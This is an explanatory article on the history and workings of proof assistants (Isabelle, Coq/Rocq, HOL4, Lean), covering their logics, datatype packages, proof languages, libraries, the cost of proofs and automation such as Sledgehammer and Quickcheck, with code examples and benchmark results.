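In the 1980s, researchers were unsure whether higher-order logic would be enough for verification. They kept proposing new logics, and each one needed a prover. Gordon, for example, had reworked LCF twice. In 1986 Paulson began to develop Isabelle, a prover that would let users describe a logic and then reason in it. He first targeted Per Martin-Löf's type theory.

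An inference rule in LCF is an ML function, so a logic with dozens of rules needs dozens of functions, plus tactics for using them backwards. Isabelle stores a rule as a template instead. This one allows ?Q to be concluded from "?P implies ?Q" and ?P:

```
?P → ?Q,   ?P   ⟹   ?Q
```

The names with question marks are holes, which Isabelle fills by unification. To reason forwards, Isabelle fits known theorems to the left-hand side. To reason backwards, it fits the goal to ?Q, which leaves two subgoals. ?P may stay open until a later step determines it.

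The holes can also stand for functions, and then there may be several ways to fill them. If F(3) has to equal 3 + 3, F(x) could be x + x, x + 3, 3 + x or 3 + 3. An Isabelle tactic therefore returns a list of possible results, and if the first doesn't lead to a proof, the prover can go back and try the next. This made it easier to write programs that search for proofs. However, users also have to trust the unification algorithm, which makes Isabelle's kernel considerably more complex than HOL's.

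For several years this general-purpose prover could not handle higher-order logic, which HOL had made popular. Its templates could not mention types, which matter in higher-order logic even though users rarely write them out. Tobias Nipkow's work on type classes solved the problem. A type class is a collection of types that share some operations and laws, such as all types with a linear order. In an example from Paulson and colleagues, once a user has shown that the complex numbers form a field and a Euclidean space, a large body of existing theorems about limits and convergence applies to them without further work.

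Nipkow did most of the work on Isabelle/HOL, which first appeared in 1991, though some timelines give 1993. Isabelle also supports other logics, and Paulson proved deep results about set theory in one of them, but most Isabelle users have chosen Isabelle/HOL.

### Coq and the calculus of constructions

Coq inherited ML and tactics from LCF, but the ideas behind its logic came from elsewhere. In 1967 and 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first system to check proofs by type-checking, as Coq does. Thierry Coquand extended this idea with the richer type theories of Martin-Löf and Jean-Yves Girard. He called the result the calculus of constructions and presented it in his doctoral thesis in January 1985. Huet wrote most of its first type checker in a version of ML that came from Edinburgh LCF.

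By late 1988 the checker was a protected module, and tactics could leave some of the slower checks to it. One was the check on universes, the levels into which Coq sorts its types to avoid the paradoxes that come with a type of all types. Inria's *Notes on the prehistory of Coq* recall that early users were puzzled when a successful proof ended with QED and, after a silence, they got an error message about universes.

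The original calculus had no built-in numbers or lists, so users had to encode the number n as a function that applies another function n times. This encoding was awkward because even subtracting 1 takes about n steps, and the principle of induction does not follow from the encoding. In 1989 Coquand and Christine Paulin-Mohring added inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The team renamed the system Coq at the end of that year and published a major release with the new logic in 1991.

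Paulin-Mohring also worked out how to extract programs from proofs. If someone proves in Coq, without extra axioms, that every list has a sorted permutation, the proof contains a method for sorting lists. Coq can remove the purely logical parts and output the rest as a program. The early history in the Rocq Prover manual calls this the feature that most clearly distinguished Coq from LCF.

### What the logics make easy or hard

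HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have nearly the same logic, apart from type classes. Their types are simple, and the prover can usually infer them. In Coq, a type can depend on values. For example, "list of n numbers" can be a type, and the type of a function that looks up the third element can exclude lists with fewer than three. In HOL, one would normally use the type of all lists and state the length as a separate condition.

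Coq's types are more expressive than HOL's but can create extra work for the user. When a list's length is part of its type, Coq does not automatically accept a list of n + 0 numbers where it expects a list of n numbers, because proving n + 0 = n requires induction. The user has to convert one into the other using that theorem. In HOL, both have the same list type, and the simplifier replaces n + 0 with n.

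The logics also differ in that HOL assumes every statement is either true or false, while Coq by default does not. Coq omits the assumption because a proof that only rules out the alternative gives no method for computing anything, but users can add it as an axiom. Neither logic allows a definition like f(n) = f(n) + 1. In HOL, a program outside the kernel has to prove that a function satisfying the user's equations exists. Coq's kernel instead checks that each recursive call is on a smaller piece of the input. This check is delicate, and the Rocq Prover's *Rocq Changelog* lists a fix in version 9.1 for an error in it that had made contradictions provable.

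Scott's logic suited the mathematical theory of programming languages, HOL suited reasoning about circuits, and Coq suited people who wanted to write a program and its proof in one language. These were not strict limits, since people have verified compilers in both Coq and HOL4.

### Lean, and the four provers in 2025 and 2026

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, uses essentially the same logic as Coq. It owes much of its popularity to mathematicians, and Paulson credits Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London with recruiting "a veritable army" of them. Lean is changing quickly. Lean (2025) lists 398 changes in version 4.25.0 of November 2025, and the developers had reached version 4.32 by July 2026.

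Coq became the Rocq Prover with version 9.0, dated 12 March 2025 (Rocq Prover, 2025). The old name, which sounds like an English vulgarity, referred to the calculus of constructions, to Coquand and to the French rooster. The developers chose the new name after polling their users, and it honours Rocquencourt, the Inria site where the work began. More than 200 people have contributed to the system, according to the Rocq Prover website. Version 9.2.0 is dated 27 March 2026 (Rocq Prover, 2026).

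Isabelle's developers released new versions in March and December 2025 and January 2026. Makarius (2026), in *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026*, scheduled the next for October. The program of the *isabelle workshop 2026* (2026) in July included new work on seL4. Amazon Web Services also uses Isabelle. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that separates customers' workloads on its cloud servers. The team spent three years on it and wrote 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, proving that a core part of the program meets its specification and protects the confidentiality and integrity of data. Paulson, who worked on the project, admits to being biased but thinks it is a big deal.

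HOL4 is also under active development. Its users and developers met for two days in June 2025 at the Cambridge offices of the chip designer Arm, as announced in Arm's *HOL4 users' workshop 2025* (2025). The August release, described by HOL4 (2025), has a simpler format for proof files, is better at proving automatically that recursive functions terminate, and includes procedures for integer arithmetic taken from HOL Light.

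## What do proof languages and libraries save the user?

In 1977 the whole Edinburgh LCF distribution took up 900 KB, including an implementation of ML. Isabelle's took up 937 KB in 1991 and 133 MB in 2019. According to Paulson and colleagues, much of that is libraries of proofs. The libraries don't make the logic more powerful, because a user could derive everything in them from the kernel's rules, but this would take a lot of patience even for a type as simple as the list.

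### From one line to a data type

HOL's basic definition rules let a user name an existing expression, or create a type as a copy of a non-empty part of an existing type. Neither rule provides lists, but a user can build them by representing a list as a pair (f, n), where n is the length and f(i) is the element at position i. The list [10, 20] has n = 2, f(0) = 10 and f(1) = 20. But f also has values at 2, 3 and so on, so many pairs would represent the same list. To prevent this, the new type should include only pairs in which f takes a fixed default value from position n onwards. The user then has to prove that such pairs exist, define the empty list and the operation that adds an element, prove an induction principle, and repeat this work for the next data type.

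Melham's datatype package does this work automatically, by the method of *Automating recursive type definitions in higher order logic* (1988). In today's Isabelle notation, this line defines the expressions of a tiny programming language:

```
datatype exp = Num int | Var string | Plus exp exp
```

An expression is a number, a variable or the sum of two expressions. From this line the package constructs the type and proves theorems such as these:

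```
distinctness   Num n ≠ Var x,   Num n ≠ Plus a b,   Var x ≠ Plus a b
injectivity    if Plus a b = Plus c d, then a = c and b = d
induction      P holds of every expression if it holds of every Num n
               and Var x, and of Plus a b whenever it holds of a and b
recursion      one equation for each of Num, Var and Plus
               determines exactly one function
```

The recursion theorem lets the user define what an expression means, given a function s from variables to their values:

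```
fun eval :: "(string ⇒ int) ⇒ exp ⇒ int" where
  "eval s (Num n) = n"
| "eval s (Var x) = s x"
| "eval s (Plus a b) = eval s a + eval s b"
```

These few lines define a small programming language in the logic, and the user can start proving theorems about it. This is why Gordon credited the package with HOL's spread beyond hardware.

LCF had similar packages, but they added the characteristic properties of a new type as axioms, which would be dangerous in HOL. Suppose a user declares a type `bad` whose elements have the form `Make p`, where `p` is any predicate on `bad`. If `Make` is injective, every predicate gives a different element, but Cantor's theorem shows that a type always has more predicates than elements. An axiom asserting injectivity would therefore make the logic inconsistent, whereas a package that has to prove injectivity would fail on this declaration.

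Melham's construction was limited. In *Foundational, Compositional (Co)datatypes for Higher-Order Logic*, Traytel, Popescu and Blanchette criticized the approach that HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL shared because it could not build new types modularly from old ones. It also did not support types with infinite elements. Their replacement can define, for example, trees in which every node has finitely many children but branches can be infinite.

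### Functions, relations and running code

Recursion over a data type covers functions like `eval`, whose recursive calls are on the parts of the input. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is different:

```
gcd m n = (if n = 0 then m else gcd n (m mod n))
```

The recursive call is on m mod n, which is always smaller than n but need not be n − 1. In general, the inputs must descend along a well-founded relation, one with no infinite descending chains. *From LCF to HOL* mentions a powerful tool by Konrad Slind for such definitions, which also ran in Isabelle/HOL. *Non-primitive Recursive Function Definitions* (1995) describes another approach, which returned to Scott's ideas. It first treats each recursive call as one that might never return. Once the user has supplied a well-founded relation and proved termination, the program derives the original equation, and the user never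 sees the undefined values.

Relations are often easier to describe by rules. These two describe which states a system can reach:

```
reach x x
if step x y and reach y z, then reach x z
```

The intended relation is the smallest one that satisfies both rules. Higher-order logic allows a direct definition in which `reach x z` means that every relation satisfying the rules relates x to z. From this definition, a package derives an induction principle for proving invariants. If the first state has a property and every step preserves it, the principle implies that every reachable state has it. Melham wrote such a package for HOL, and *Inductive definitions* (Harrison, 1995) describes another. Harrison used it to give a simple proof of the theorem that justifies well-founded recursion, and then to generate recursive data types from only the axiom that an infinite set exists.

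Many of these definitions can also run. Isabelle's code generator reads equations like those for `eval` from left to right and translates them into Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. It can also translate some relations, after working out which arguments are inputs. For example, from the relation "joining the lists xs and ys gives zs", it can generate a program that computes zs from xs and ys, or one that lists all the ways to cut a given zs in two. The user can also replace an abstract set with a search tree and prove that the results stay the same.

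Running a definition is an easy way to find mistakes in it before trying to prove anything. Generating code from definitions can also produce usable software, as Coq's program extraction did for CompCert. Paulson and colleagues report that a verified model checker ran 10 to 50 times slower than the standard tool SPIN, while a verified program that checks the output of logic solvers was twice as fast as the usual unverified one. Anyone who relies on the generated code has to trust the translation as well as the kernel. Lars Hupel's alternative translator produces CakeML and comes with a proof, but in 2019 a gap remained because the CakeML compiler was verified in HOL4, not Isabelle.

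### One proof in three languages

Suppose a program reads the element at position i of an array of length n, and the user has already proved four facts:

```
safe      : lower → upper → access_ok
lower_ok  : lower
upper_if  : in_loop → upper
loop_ok   : in_loop
```

Here `lower` stands for 0 ≤ i, `upper` for i < n, and `in_loop` for a condition that the surrounding loop guarantees. The goal is `access_ok`. Binder, Lachnitt and Kosaian (2026), in *Apply2Isar*, use a lemma of this shape to compare two styles of Isabelle proof. In HOL Light, the proof is an ML program:

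```
prove (`access_ok`,
  MATCH_MP_TAC safe THEN CONJ_TAC THENL
   [ACCEPT_TAC lower_ok;
    MATCH_MP_TAC upper_if THEN ACCEPT_TAC loop_ok])
```

`THEN` runs one tactic after another, and `THENL` takes a list with one tactic for each subgoal. (This version of `safe` has to join its two conditions with "and".) Coq users write commands in a language called Ltac:

```
Lemma access : access_ok.
Proof.
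  apply safe.
  - exact lower_ok.
  - apply upper_if. exact loop_ok.
Qed.
```

Both scripts work backwards from the goal, and neither shows what the remaining goals are. Paulson and colleagues compare reading such a script to "playing blindfold chess". Isar, the proof language that Isabelle gained in the late 1990s, has the user write the intermediate statements out:

```
lemma access: "access_ok"
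proof -
  have a: "lower" by (rule lower_ok)
  have b: "in_loop" by (rule loop_ok)
  from b have c: "upper" by (rule upper_if)
  from a c show "access_ok" by (rule safe)
qed
```

If a colleague changes `safe` so that `upper` comes before `lower`, all three proofs break. The HOL Light and Coq scripts fail at `lower_ok`, because the first subgoal is now `upper`. This location is misleading, since nothing is wrong with `lower_ok`. The Isar proof fails at its last step, which uses `safe`. The first three steps still work, and the text shows that the last one was meant to get `access_ok` from `lower` and `upper`. Writing `from c a` repairs it.

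In a proof this short, any of the three is easy to fix. But in a long script, a change somewhere else may cause an automatic tactic to leave a slightly different goal. The next ten commands may still run on the wrong goal before one fails, and the script has no record of what the goal should have been.

Binder and colleagues concede that tactic scripts are sometimes easier to write, since a user can try one command after another and see the result at once. Their tool replays an Isabelle script, records the goals after each command and prints them in reverse order as an Isar proof. It produced a complete or partial translation in 95% to 99% of tests on thousands of existing proofs.

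Coq users can also state intermediate claims. SSReflect, a tactic language by Georges Gonthier that grew out of his proof of the four colour theorem, has a `have` command for this:

```
have up : upper := upper_if loop_ok.
exact: (safe lower_ok up).
```

Ltac's strength is that users can write their own tactics in it without programming in OCaml. This one splits every "and" it can find, both in the goal and in the assumptions:

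```
Ltac split_all := repeat match goal with
  | |- _ /\ _       => split
  | H : _ /\ _ |- _ => destruct H
  end.
```

Isabelle has a similar language, Eisbach, in which users combine existing proof methods into new ones.

### Proving a theorem once for many structures

The natural numbers are partially ordered by both ≤ and "divides", so a theorem about partial orders should not need a separate proof for each. Type classes avoid some of this repetition. For example, they let the complex numbers inherit theorems about limits. However, a type can belong to a class in only one way, so if the natural numbers are already an ordered type under ≤, they can't also be one under "divides".

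An Isabelle locale is more flexible than a type class. It is a named set of parameters and assumptions, such as a relation that is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric. The user proves theorems inside the locale, then applies them to a particular relation by proving that it satisfies the assumptions. The user can do this for ≤, ≥ and "divides" on the same type.

General theorems like these can make individual proofs much shorter, though not always the whole development. *IsaGraphLib* (2026) reports the size of a library of graph algorithms before and after a restructuring. The median proof went from 8 lines to 2, and the total for proofs from 1,342 to 1,055. But definitions and statements grew from 472 lines to 917, so the whole text became slightly longer.

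### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle's shared library is the Archive of Formal Proofs, which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004. It grew from 480 articles and 2.25 million lines in 2019 to 929 articles by 566 authors and 5.3 million lines by 2025. Eberl expected it to reach 1,000 articles in 2026 (*The Archive of Formal Proofs*). Lean's Mathlib reached 2 million lines in October 2025 (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*).

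Like a journal, the Archive of Formal Proofs has editors who review submissions, but it also continuously tests and maintains its entries against the current Isabelle release. According to Eberl, one of the editors, whoever breaks an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two. An Isabelle developer who changes a basic theorem may therefore have to repair strangers' proofs on unfamiliar subjects.

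Eberl thinks this arrangement works very well but may discourage improvements, since any small change can break many entries. Keeping proofs outside the archive is worse, because they soon stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. Eberl gives Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem as a "sad example". The seL4 proofs are also outside the archive, so their own team has to maintain them.

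The archive saves less work than its size suggests, because most entries are not used by any other entry. Useful lemmas are often buried in entries on other subjects. Theorems about polynomials in several variables, for example, are scattered over half a dozen such entries, so someone who needs them must import unrelated material or prove them again. Funding is also a concern. Paulson and Nipkow have retired, and in 2025 Nipkow's group in Munich, whose servers test the archive, was due to close.

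Coq's packages together contain much more text than the archive, according to Eberl, but they aren't kept in one place, overlap a good deal and don't all work together. Mathematical Components is a more unified Coq library. Gonthier's team built it in SSReflect and used it to prove the odd order theorem, a large result about finite groups, in 2012. Where possible, the library defines a property as a program that returns true or false. If "even" is defined this way, Coq's kernel runs the program on 1,000, gets "true" and accepts the proof that 1,000 is even. The proof would take 500 steps if "even" were defined by rules.

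### Editors and parallel checking

Edinburgh LCF users typed one command at a time at a terminal and read the reply. When screens became large enough for two windows, people kept the script in one and pasted commands into the other. Proof General, an Emacs extension from around 1998, automated the pasting for Coq and Isabelle. It marks the part of the script the prover has processed and locks it, so the user has to step back before changing an earlier line. CoqIDE works in much the same way.

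Isabelle dropped this model in 2014 in favour of PIDE, an interface by Makarius Wenzel in which no text is locked. The user edits anywhere, and Isabelle rechecks whatever the edit affects, using several processor cores. Isar helps with this because its text states each intermediate claim, so Isabelle can check the proof of one claim while using that claim in another proof. In a tactic script, Isabelle can't determine the goal for the tenth command until it has run the first nine.

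The archive's maintenance rule also depends on fast checking, since developers need to know what a change has broken. By 2024, testing Isabelle and the archive without the slow entries often took one to two hours on a powerful server. A new system divides the work among several machines. With eight machines, it tests Isabelle in 10 minutes and the archive, without its very slowest entries, in 45 minutes.

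### What proofs cost to write and to keep

A common measure of effort is the de Bruijn factor, the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the ordinary proof, with both texts compressed. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as a typical value and 10 as not unusual. Its own proof takes 240 lines of Isabelle and has a factor below 1. The original paper's literature review and bibliography lower this factor, but about 53 of the 240 lines raise it by proving steps that the paper left out.

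Software verifications usually have no paper proof to compare with, so a manager needs another way to estimate the work. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for one in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015). They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in the archive. For each lemma, they counted the different definitions its statement involves. Proof length grew with the square of this number, so a statement with twice as many definitions tended to need about four times as much proof.

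Many statements mention details that their proofs never use, and the fit was good only after the researchers left those definitions out of the count. That is easy once the proof exists, but an estimate is needed beforehand. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reply in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that an experienced engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance. They also report a later study of the whole archive, in which the quadratic relation held well for only about 50 of some 200 articles. Software verifications were prominent among the best fits.

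Within one project, at least, the number of lines of proof is a reasonable guide to working time. When Klein and colleagues compared the size of six seL4 proofs and three specifications with the person-weeks spent on each, a linear fit explained 91% of the variation in effort. Together the two results suggest that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, dividing a system into two equal parts that can be specified and proved separately would halve the work. But the studies measured size in different ways, and Klein and colleagues do not claim to have a model that predicts costs.

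The work of maintaining proofs is harder to measure. In a mailing-list message, *AFP statistics* (2017), Tobias Nipkow recalled that people eventually modify roughly every second line of an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, but he could not remember exactly what the figure measured.

Lean Pool, a collection of Lean proofs that AI agents maintain, has kept more precise records. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, a paper written mostly by AI, counts the projects that no longer compiled after each of six upgrades of Lean and its library:

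| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

Four of the six upgrades broke at least half the projects. The count doesn't distinguish a project with one bad line from one with hundreds, so it shows how often projects need repairs but not how long the repairs take. AI agents did most of these repairs, although the last upgrade needed further work after their first attempt.

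## How does automation such as Sledgehammer find proofs?

Deriving t = s from s = t takes five kernel steps in HOL Light. Nobody could choose every such step by hand in a proof about an operating system, so proof assistants include programs that choose them. The older ones rewrite terms, apply rules from the library or solve arithmetic. Sledgehammer, which Isabelle gained in 2007, calls separate theorem provers and turns what they find into an Isabelle proof, and the kernel still checks every step.

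### Conditional rewriting

The simplifier rewrites a goal with equations that the user has already proved, replacing left-hand sides with right-hand sides. As in Paulson's LCF simplifier, these equations can have conditions. In this one, `xs @ ys` joins two lists and `xs ! i` is the element at position i, counting from 0:

```
if i < length xs, then (xs @ ys) ! i = xs ! i
```

Suppose xs has length 5 and the goal is (xs @ ys) ! 3 = xs ! 3. The left side fits the rule with i = 3, so the simplifier calls itself to prove the condition 3 < length xs. It replaces length xs with 5, and then 3 < 5 with True. Now it can apply the rule, which turns the goal into xs ! 3 = xs ! 3.

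If a faulty simplifier skipped proving the condition, the kernel would give it only the theorem "if 3 < length xs, then (xs @ ys) ! 3 = xs ! 3". The proof would then fail, because the simplifier needs the equation without the condition.

A rule like x + y = y + x could make the simplifier loop forever, so Isabelle applies such a rule only if the result comes earlier in a fixed ordering of terms. Isabelle's rewrite rules can also contain placeholders for functions and predicates. For example, one rule replaces "there is an x such that x = t and P(x)" with P(t), whatever P is. Paulson and colleagues believe that Isabelle was the first prover to support rules of this kind.

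### Library facts as rules

Isabelle's classical reasoner searches for proofs with rules that each concern a single symbol. These are some of its rules for sets:

```
to prove a ∈ A ∩ B,   prove a ∈ A and a ∈ B
from a ∈ A ∩ B,       conclude a ∈ A and a ∈ B
to prove A ⊆ B,       take any a ∈ A and prove a ∈ B
```

To prove A ∩ B ⊆ B ∩ A, the reasoner takes any a ∈ A ∩ B and has to show a ∈ B ∩ A. From the assumption it concludes a ∈ A and a ∈ B, the two facts it needs. It could instead expand ∩ and ⊆ into their definitions, but then it would have to search for a proof of a much larger formula.

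Hundreds of such rules can coexist because only a few fit any particular goal. The reasoner uses Isabelle's unification to fill in unknown values and backtracking to try alternatives. Every rule is a theorem, so a bad choice only wastes time. Users can add rules about their own definitions, and the command `auto` combines the reasoner with the simplifier.

Arithmetic has its own procedures. Suppose i, n and m are integers with i < n and n ≤ m, and the goal is i + 1 ≤ m. The procedure assumes the opposite, which for integers means m ≤ i, and adds up three inequalities:

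```
i + 1 ≤ n
n     ≤ m
m     ≤ i
---------------------------
i + 1 + n + m ≤ n + m + i,   so 1 ≤ 0
```

In harder problems, the procedure must first multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers. These numbers are difficult to find, but any program can do the search because the kernel only has to check the multiplication and addition. In 2009 Isabelle also gained a link to a remote numerical optimizer for polynomials, which works on the same principle. To show that x² − 2x + 1 is never negative, the optimizer only needs to return (x − 1)², which Isabelle can check by multiplying it out.

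### Why earlier links to outside provers failed

Automatic theorem provers such as Vampire, SPASS and E work without user interaction. They mostly handle first-order logic, and many are based on resolution. A resolution prover negates the goal and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to conclude "B or C". In principle, resolution can find a proof of any first-order theorem, but in practice the results were often disappointing.

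By the early 2000s these provers were far stronger than the classical reasoner, yet resolution had a bad reputation. Natarajan Shankar, one of the developers of PVS, argued in 2002 that a general language for stating problems does not imply a general method for solving them. He wrote that uniform proof search in first-order logic "shows very little promise".

Paulson had been verifying cryptographic protocols in Isabelle when Ernie Cohen presented a program that did this automatically, using SPASS to prove its theorems. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer* that he was suspicious and questioned Cohen closely, but the results were right.

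Other researchers had connected interactive and automatic provers before Sledgehammer. Paulson and Blanchette's *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer, a Practical Link* reports that users of some earlier systems had to collect all the potentially relevant facts and restate the problem in first-order logic. This could take hours, and the prover might still fail. Paulson wanted users to get a proof with one click, as text they could paste into their own proof, without having to trust the external prover.

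### One lemma through Sledgehammer

Paulson and Blanchette illustrate the process with a small lemma about lists. `tl xs` is the list xs without its first element, and `tl []` is the empty list:

```
length (tl xs) ≤ length xs
```

**Selecting facts.** Isabelle had about 10,000 theorems available, and even hundreds of irrelevant ones could overwhelm the provers of the time. Sledgehammer's original filter scores each theorem by the symbols it shares with the goal, with more weight for rare symbols. It selects the best, adds their symbols to its list and repeats. The proof below uses these five facts, in which `drop n xs` removes the first n elements and `take n xs` keeps only those:

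```
tl.simps(1)           tl [] = []
append_Nil2           xs @ [] = xs
drop_tl               drop n (tl xs) = tl (drop n xs)
drop_eq_Nil           drop n xs = []  exactly when  length xs ≤ n
append_eq_conv_conj   xs @ ys = zs  exactly when
                      xs = take (length xs) zs and ys = drop (length xs) zs
```

The second fact, `append_Nil2`, shares no symbols with the goal. The filter can find it only after selecting other facts that contain `@` and `[]`, which is why the filter works in rounds. A newer filter also learns from earlier proofs which facts tend to be useful.

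The list lemma is easy to translate into first-order logic, but many Isabelle statements are not. For example, `map f xs` takes the function `f` as an argument and applies it to every element of `xs`, but first-order logic doesn't allow functions as arguments. Sledgehammer can treat `f` as an ordinary object and add a symbol `app` that applies one object to another, so `map f xs` becomes `app(app(map, f), xs)`.

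Types were harder to translate because labelling every term with its type cluttered the problem. The first version therefore left out most of the labels, which made the translation unsound. For example, any two elements of a one-element type are equal. Without the type, this fact becomes "any two things are equal". Josef Urban's learning prover MaLARea found an inconsistency in the translated library and used it to "prove" every problem in Sledgehammer's test suite. Isabelle's kernel would have rejected all those proofs. Later versions use sound, efficient translations.

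Sledgehammer runs several provers in parallel. Vampire found a proof of the list lemma, which can be turned into a direct argument. Since xs @ [] = xs, dropping length xs elements from xs leaves []. The tail of [] is also [], so by `drop_tl`, dropping length xs elements from tl xs leaves []. By `drop_eq_Nil`, tl xs then has at most length xs elements. A person would more likely consider empty and non-empty lists separately.

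Sledgehammer's developers first tried to repeat each step of the outside prover's proof in Isabelle, but the provers' output was too vague, and this worked for only a handful of proofs. So they kept only the names of the facts used in the proof. Sledgehammer passes these names to Metis, a small resolution-style prover that Joe Hurd designed for use with proof assistants like HOL4. Metis is much weaker than an outside prover such as Vampire, but with five facts instead of hundreds it can usually find its own proof. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) explains that Metis writes its proofs with six simple rules, and Isabelle repeats each step through its kernel. The user gets one line that calls `metis` with the names of the five facts, which Isabelle can check again later without Vampire. Paulson heard that Christoph Weidenbach,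 who developed the prover SPASS, was shocked that Sledgehammer used it only to find out which facts were needed.

Metis sometimes runs out of time, especially when the outside prover has used facts it didn't need. Sledgehammer can then call the outside prover again with fewer facts. In one extreme case this reduced 52 facts to 3. Sledgehammer can also fill in the variables in the facts. For a lemma in geometry, Metis could not find a proof within one second from four general facts, but took 50 milliseconds once Sledgehammer had filled in the specific points.

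SMT solvers can produce more detailed proofs, which Isabelle can replay step by step. Its `smt` method has a small program for most kinds of step. In *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues extended this method to the solver cvc5. They had to repair gaps in both Isabelle and cvc5, because Isabelle's replay code had become too specific to another solver, veriT.

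### How many goals can it prove?

Böhme and Nipkow reported the first large test in *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010). They ran E, SPASS and Vampire on all 1,240 goals in seven Isabelle theories written without Sledgehammer. With two minutes per prover, Sledgehammer produced Isabelle proofs for 48% of the goals, ranging from 18% in a theory about Fourier transforms to 63% in one about algebra. Running all three provers for five seconds gave 44%, as many as the best single prover achieved in two minutes.

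Many of these goals were trivial, meaning that a standard command like `auto` could prove them without help. Out of every 100 goals, 53 were trivial and 47 were not. Sledgehammer proved about 45 goals, but only about 16 of them were non-trivial. Its success rate on the goals where users needed help was therefore about 34%. Later that year, Paulson and Blanchette reported 52% overall and 38% on non-trivial goals, with newer versions and a fourth prover. (They also defined "trivial" slightly differently.)

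*Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) tested provers on 5,000 goals from 50 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, giving each prover 30 seconds. The best, cvc5, proved 2,859 in its best configuration. All the provers and configurations together proved 3,508, or 70.1%. This rate is not directly comparable with the 48% from 2010, because the goals were different and the researchers did not try to rebuild the proofs in Isabelle.

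The number of facts supplied to the prover also affected the results. In one configuration, cvc5 proved 1,309 goals with 16 facts, 2,779 with 512, and 2,669 with 1,024. With too few facts, a necessary one may be missing, and with too many, the search gets harder. The first-order translation did not seem to be a major obstacle, since only 146 of the 3,321 goals proved in one set of runs needed a higher-order format.

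*Sledgehammering Without ATPs* (2025) tested how well Isabelle's built-in proof methods do without outside provers. On another 5,000 goals, Sledgehammer's usual outside provers proved 72.1% in 30 seconds. The built-in methods proved 28.5% alone and 46.8% with facts chosen by Sledgehammer's filter. Together, the two approaches proved 74.6%. The filter is therefore useful even without outside provers, but the outside provers still prove many more goals.

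Rebuilding the proofs is also a smaller problem now. Bartl and colleagues collected 3,373 proofs from outside provers, and Isabelle could rebuild 92.7% of them as ordinary one-line proofs with Metis alone.

Solving three quarters of the test goals is easier than doing three quarters of the work in a new project, because the goals come from finished proofs. They are true, and someone has already divided the problem into manageable steps and found the right definitions. Ringer and colleagues make a similar point about tests on standard libraries. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's performance "far from satisfactory" for its own tasks in systems software, but Sledgehammer could often finish a proof after another program had broken the goal into simpler ones. Paulson similarly advises users to run `auto` first and then try Sledgehammer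 on each remaining goal.

### Hammers for HOL4 and Coq

Tools like Sledgehammer are known as hammers. HOL4's logic is close to Isabelle's, so a hammer for HOL4 can use much of the same approach. *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4* (2015) describes such a hammer and a test on 9,434 theorems from HOL4's libraries. In one experiment, the provers received the facts used in the original proofs and proved three percent more than in a similar experiment with HOL Light. Brown and colleagues later gave 19 provers 12,140 HOL4 theorems, again with only the necessary facts. The best prover solved 7,090, or 58%, according to Desharnais and colleagues. Supplying those facts makes the test easier than real use, where the user would not have them, but a whole theorem is generally harder to prove than one goal inside a proof.

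Coq's dependent types make it harder to translate problems and rebuild proofs. For example, lists of n + 0 numbers and lists of n numbers have different types in Coq, so if v has n numbers, the plain equation "v joined to the empty list equals v" is not well-formed. An outside prover that ignores types could use this equation and find a proof with no counterpart in Coq. If the translation keeps the types, it also has to translate the numbers and programs inside them, which makes the problem larger.

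Outside provers also use classical logic, which assumes that every statement is true or false. Coq does not assume this by default. *Hammering towards QED* describes Agda and Matita, two other provers based on type theory, as similarly hard to connect to classical provers.

In *Hammer for Coq*, Czajka and Kaliszyk (2018) dealt with these problems in CoqHammer. They devised a translation they call "sufficiently" sound and complete for practical use, and wrote their own proof search to rebuild the results in Coq's logic. CoqHammer re-proved 44.5% of the theorems in Coq's standard library. Ringer and colleagues compare this with about 40% for HOL Light and up to 70% for Isabelle, but the tests used different libraries and kinds of goals.

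In 2022 Paulson wrote that well-funded groups working with dependent types still hadn't matched Sledgehammer, which Cambridge had built with a single grant of £250,000. He has long preferred higher-order logic, and CoqHammer already existed by then, but Coq did get a full hammer about a decade after Isabelle.

### Finding false statements

A hammer is little help when the goal is false. It runs out of time, just as it does on a true goal that is too hard, and the user may spend hours looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Paulson and colleagues give this example, where `rev` reverses a list:

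```
lemma "rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys"
```

Quickcheck immediately reports a counterexample, with xs = [a1] and ys = [a2]. The left side is then [a2, a1] and the right side [a1, a2]. The correct statement has `rev ys @ rev xs` on the right.

The original Quickcheck translated definitions into a program and ran it on random values. This works badly for statements with a condition that random values rarely satisfy, such as "if xs is sorted, then inserting x in the right place keeps it sorted". Only one of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten different numbers is sorted, so nearly every random list of that length would fail the condition and leave the claim untested. Lukas Bulwahn later added exhaustive testing of small values, and generators that construct values satisfying the condition. Quickcheck runs automatically whenever a user states a lemma.

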